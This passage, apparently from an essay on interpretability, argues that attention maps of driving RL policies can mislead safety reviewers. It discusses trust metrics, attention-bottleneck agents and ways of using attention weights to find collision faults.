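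That familiarity can make a driving map more persuasive but no more informative. Suppose a policy follows the 20-metre distance rule and a safety reviewer examines it at a junction where traffic moves at 8 metres per second. Any car beyond the limit needs at least 2.5 seconds to arrive, so the policy's decisions look well timed. The maps show weight on the approaching car each time the policy waits, and the reviewer concludes that the policy predicts conflicts. On a road where traffic moves at 15 metres per second, a car just beyond the limit arrives in 1.3 seconds, and the policy pulls out in front of it, even though the weight may well be on that car.

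Suppose the policy handles 90 of 100 scenes safely and fails in the other 10. A reviewer who sees a sensible attention map in every scene, and so expects success in all of them, has what Akula and Zhu would call a positive trust of 100 per cent and a negative trust of zero. A second reviewer who wrongly doubts 9 of the safe scenes but anticipates 8 of the failures has a positive trust of 90 per cent and a negative trust of 80 per cent, and would be much more useful.

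### Maps as a source of hypotheses

Some researchers claim much more for attention. *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (Mott, Zoran and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent whose attention forms a bottleneck between its view of the environment and its actions. The paper states that the output of the attention allows direct observation of the information the agent uses. The design partly supports this claim, because information that can't get through the bottleneck can't affect the action. But seeing what enters the later layers doesn't show which parts of it they use or what they compute.

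More modestly, attention maps can help an experimenter decide which tests to run first. The policy already computes the weights, so a program can record them for every moment of every drive. Testing what a policy computes takes more work, mainly because an experimenter could delete, move, turn or speed up any vehicle at any moment. The turning car in Leurent and Mercat's pictures, for example, is a reason to test heading separately from distance.

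Attention maps can also help expose faults. If another car is two seconds from colliding with the agent's car and has a weight below 0.02 in every head of an ego-attention network, the policy probably can't respond to it properly. A program could search thousands of recorded drives for such moments, and an engineer could then check whether changing the other car's position or speed affects the agent's action.

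The two crashes in Dahra's evaluation would have been good cases for trying this. If the agent put almost no weight on the car it hit, the fault is probably in how it computes the weights, so the query-key matrices would be worth examining. If the weight was high, the cause is more likely in the values or the output layers, unless the agent detected the danger correctly but too late to stop.
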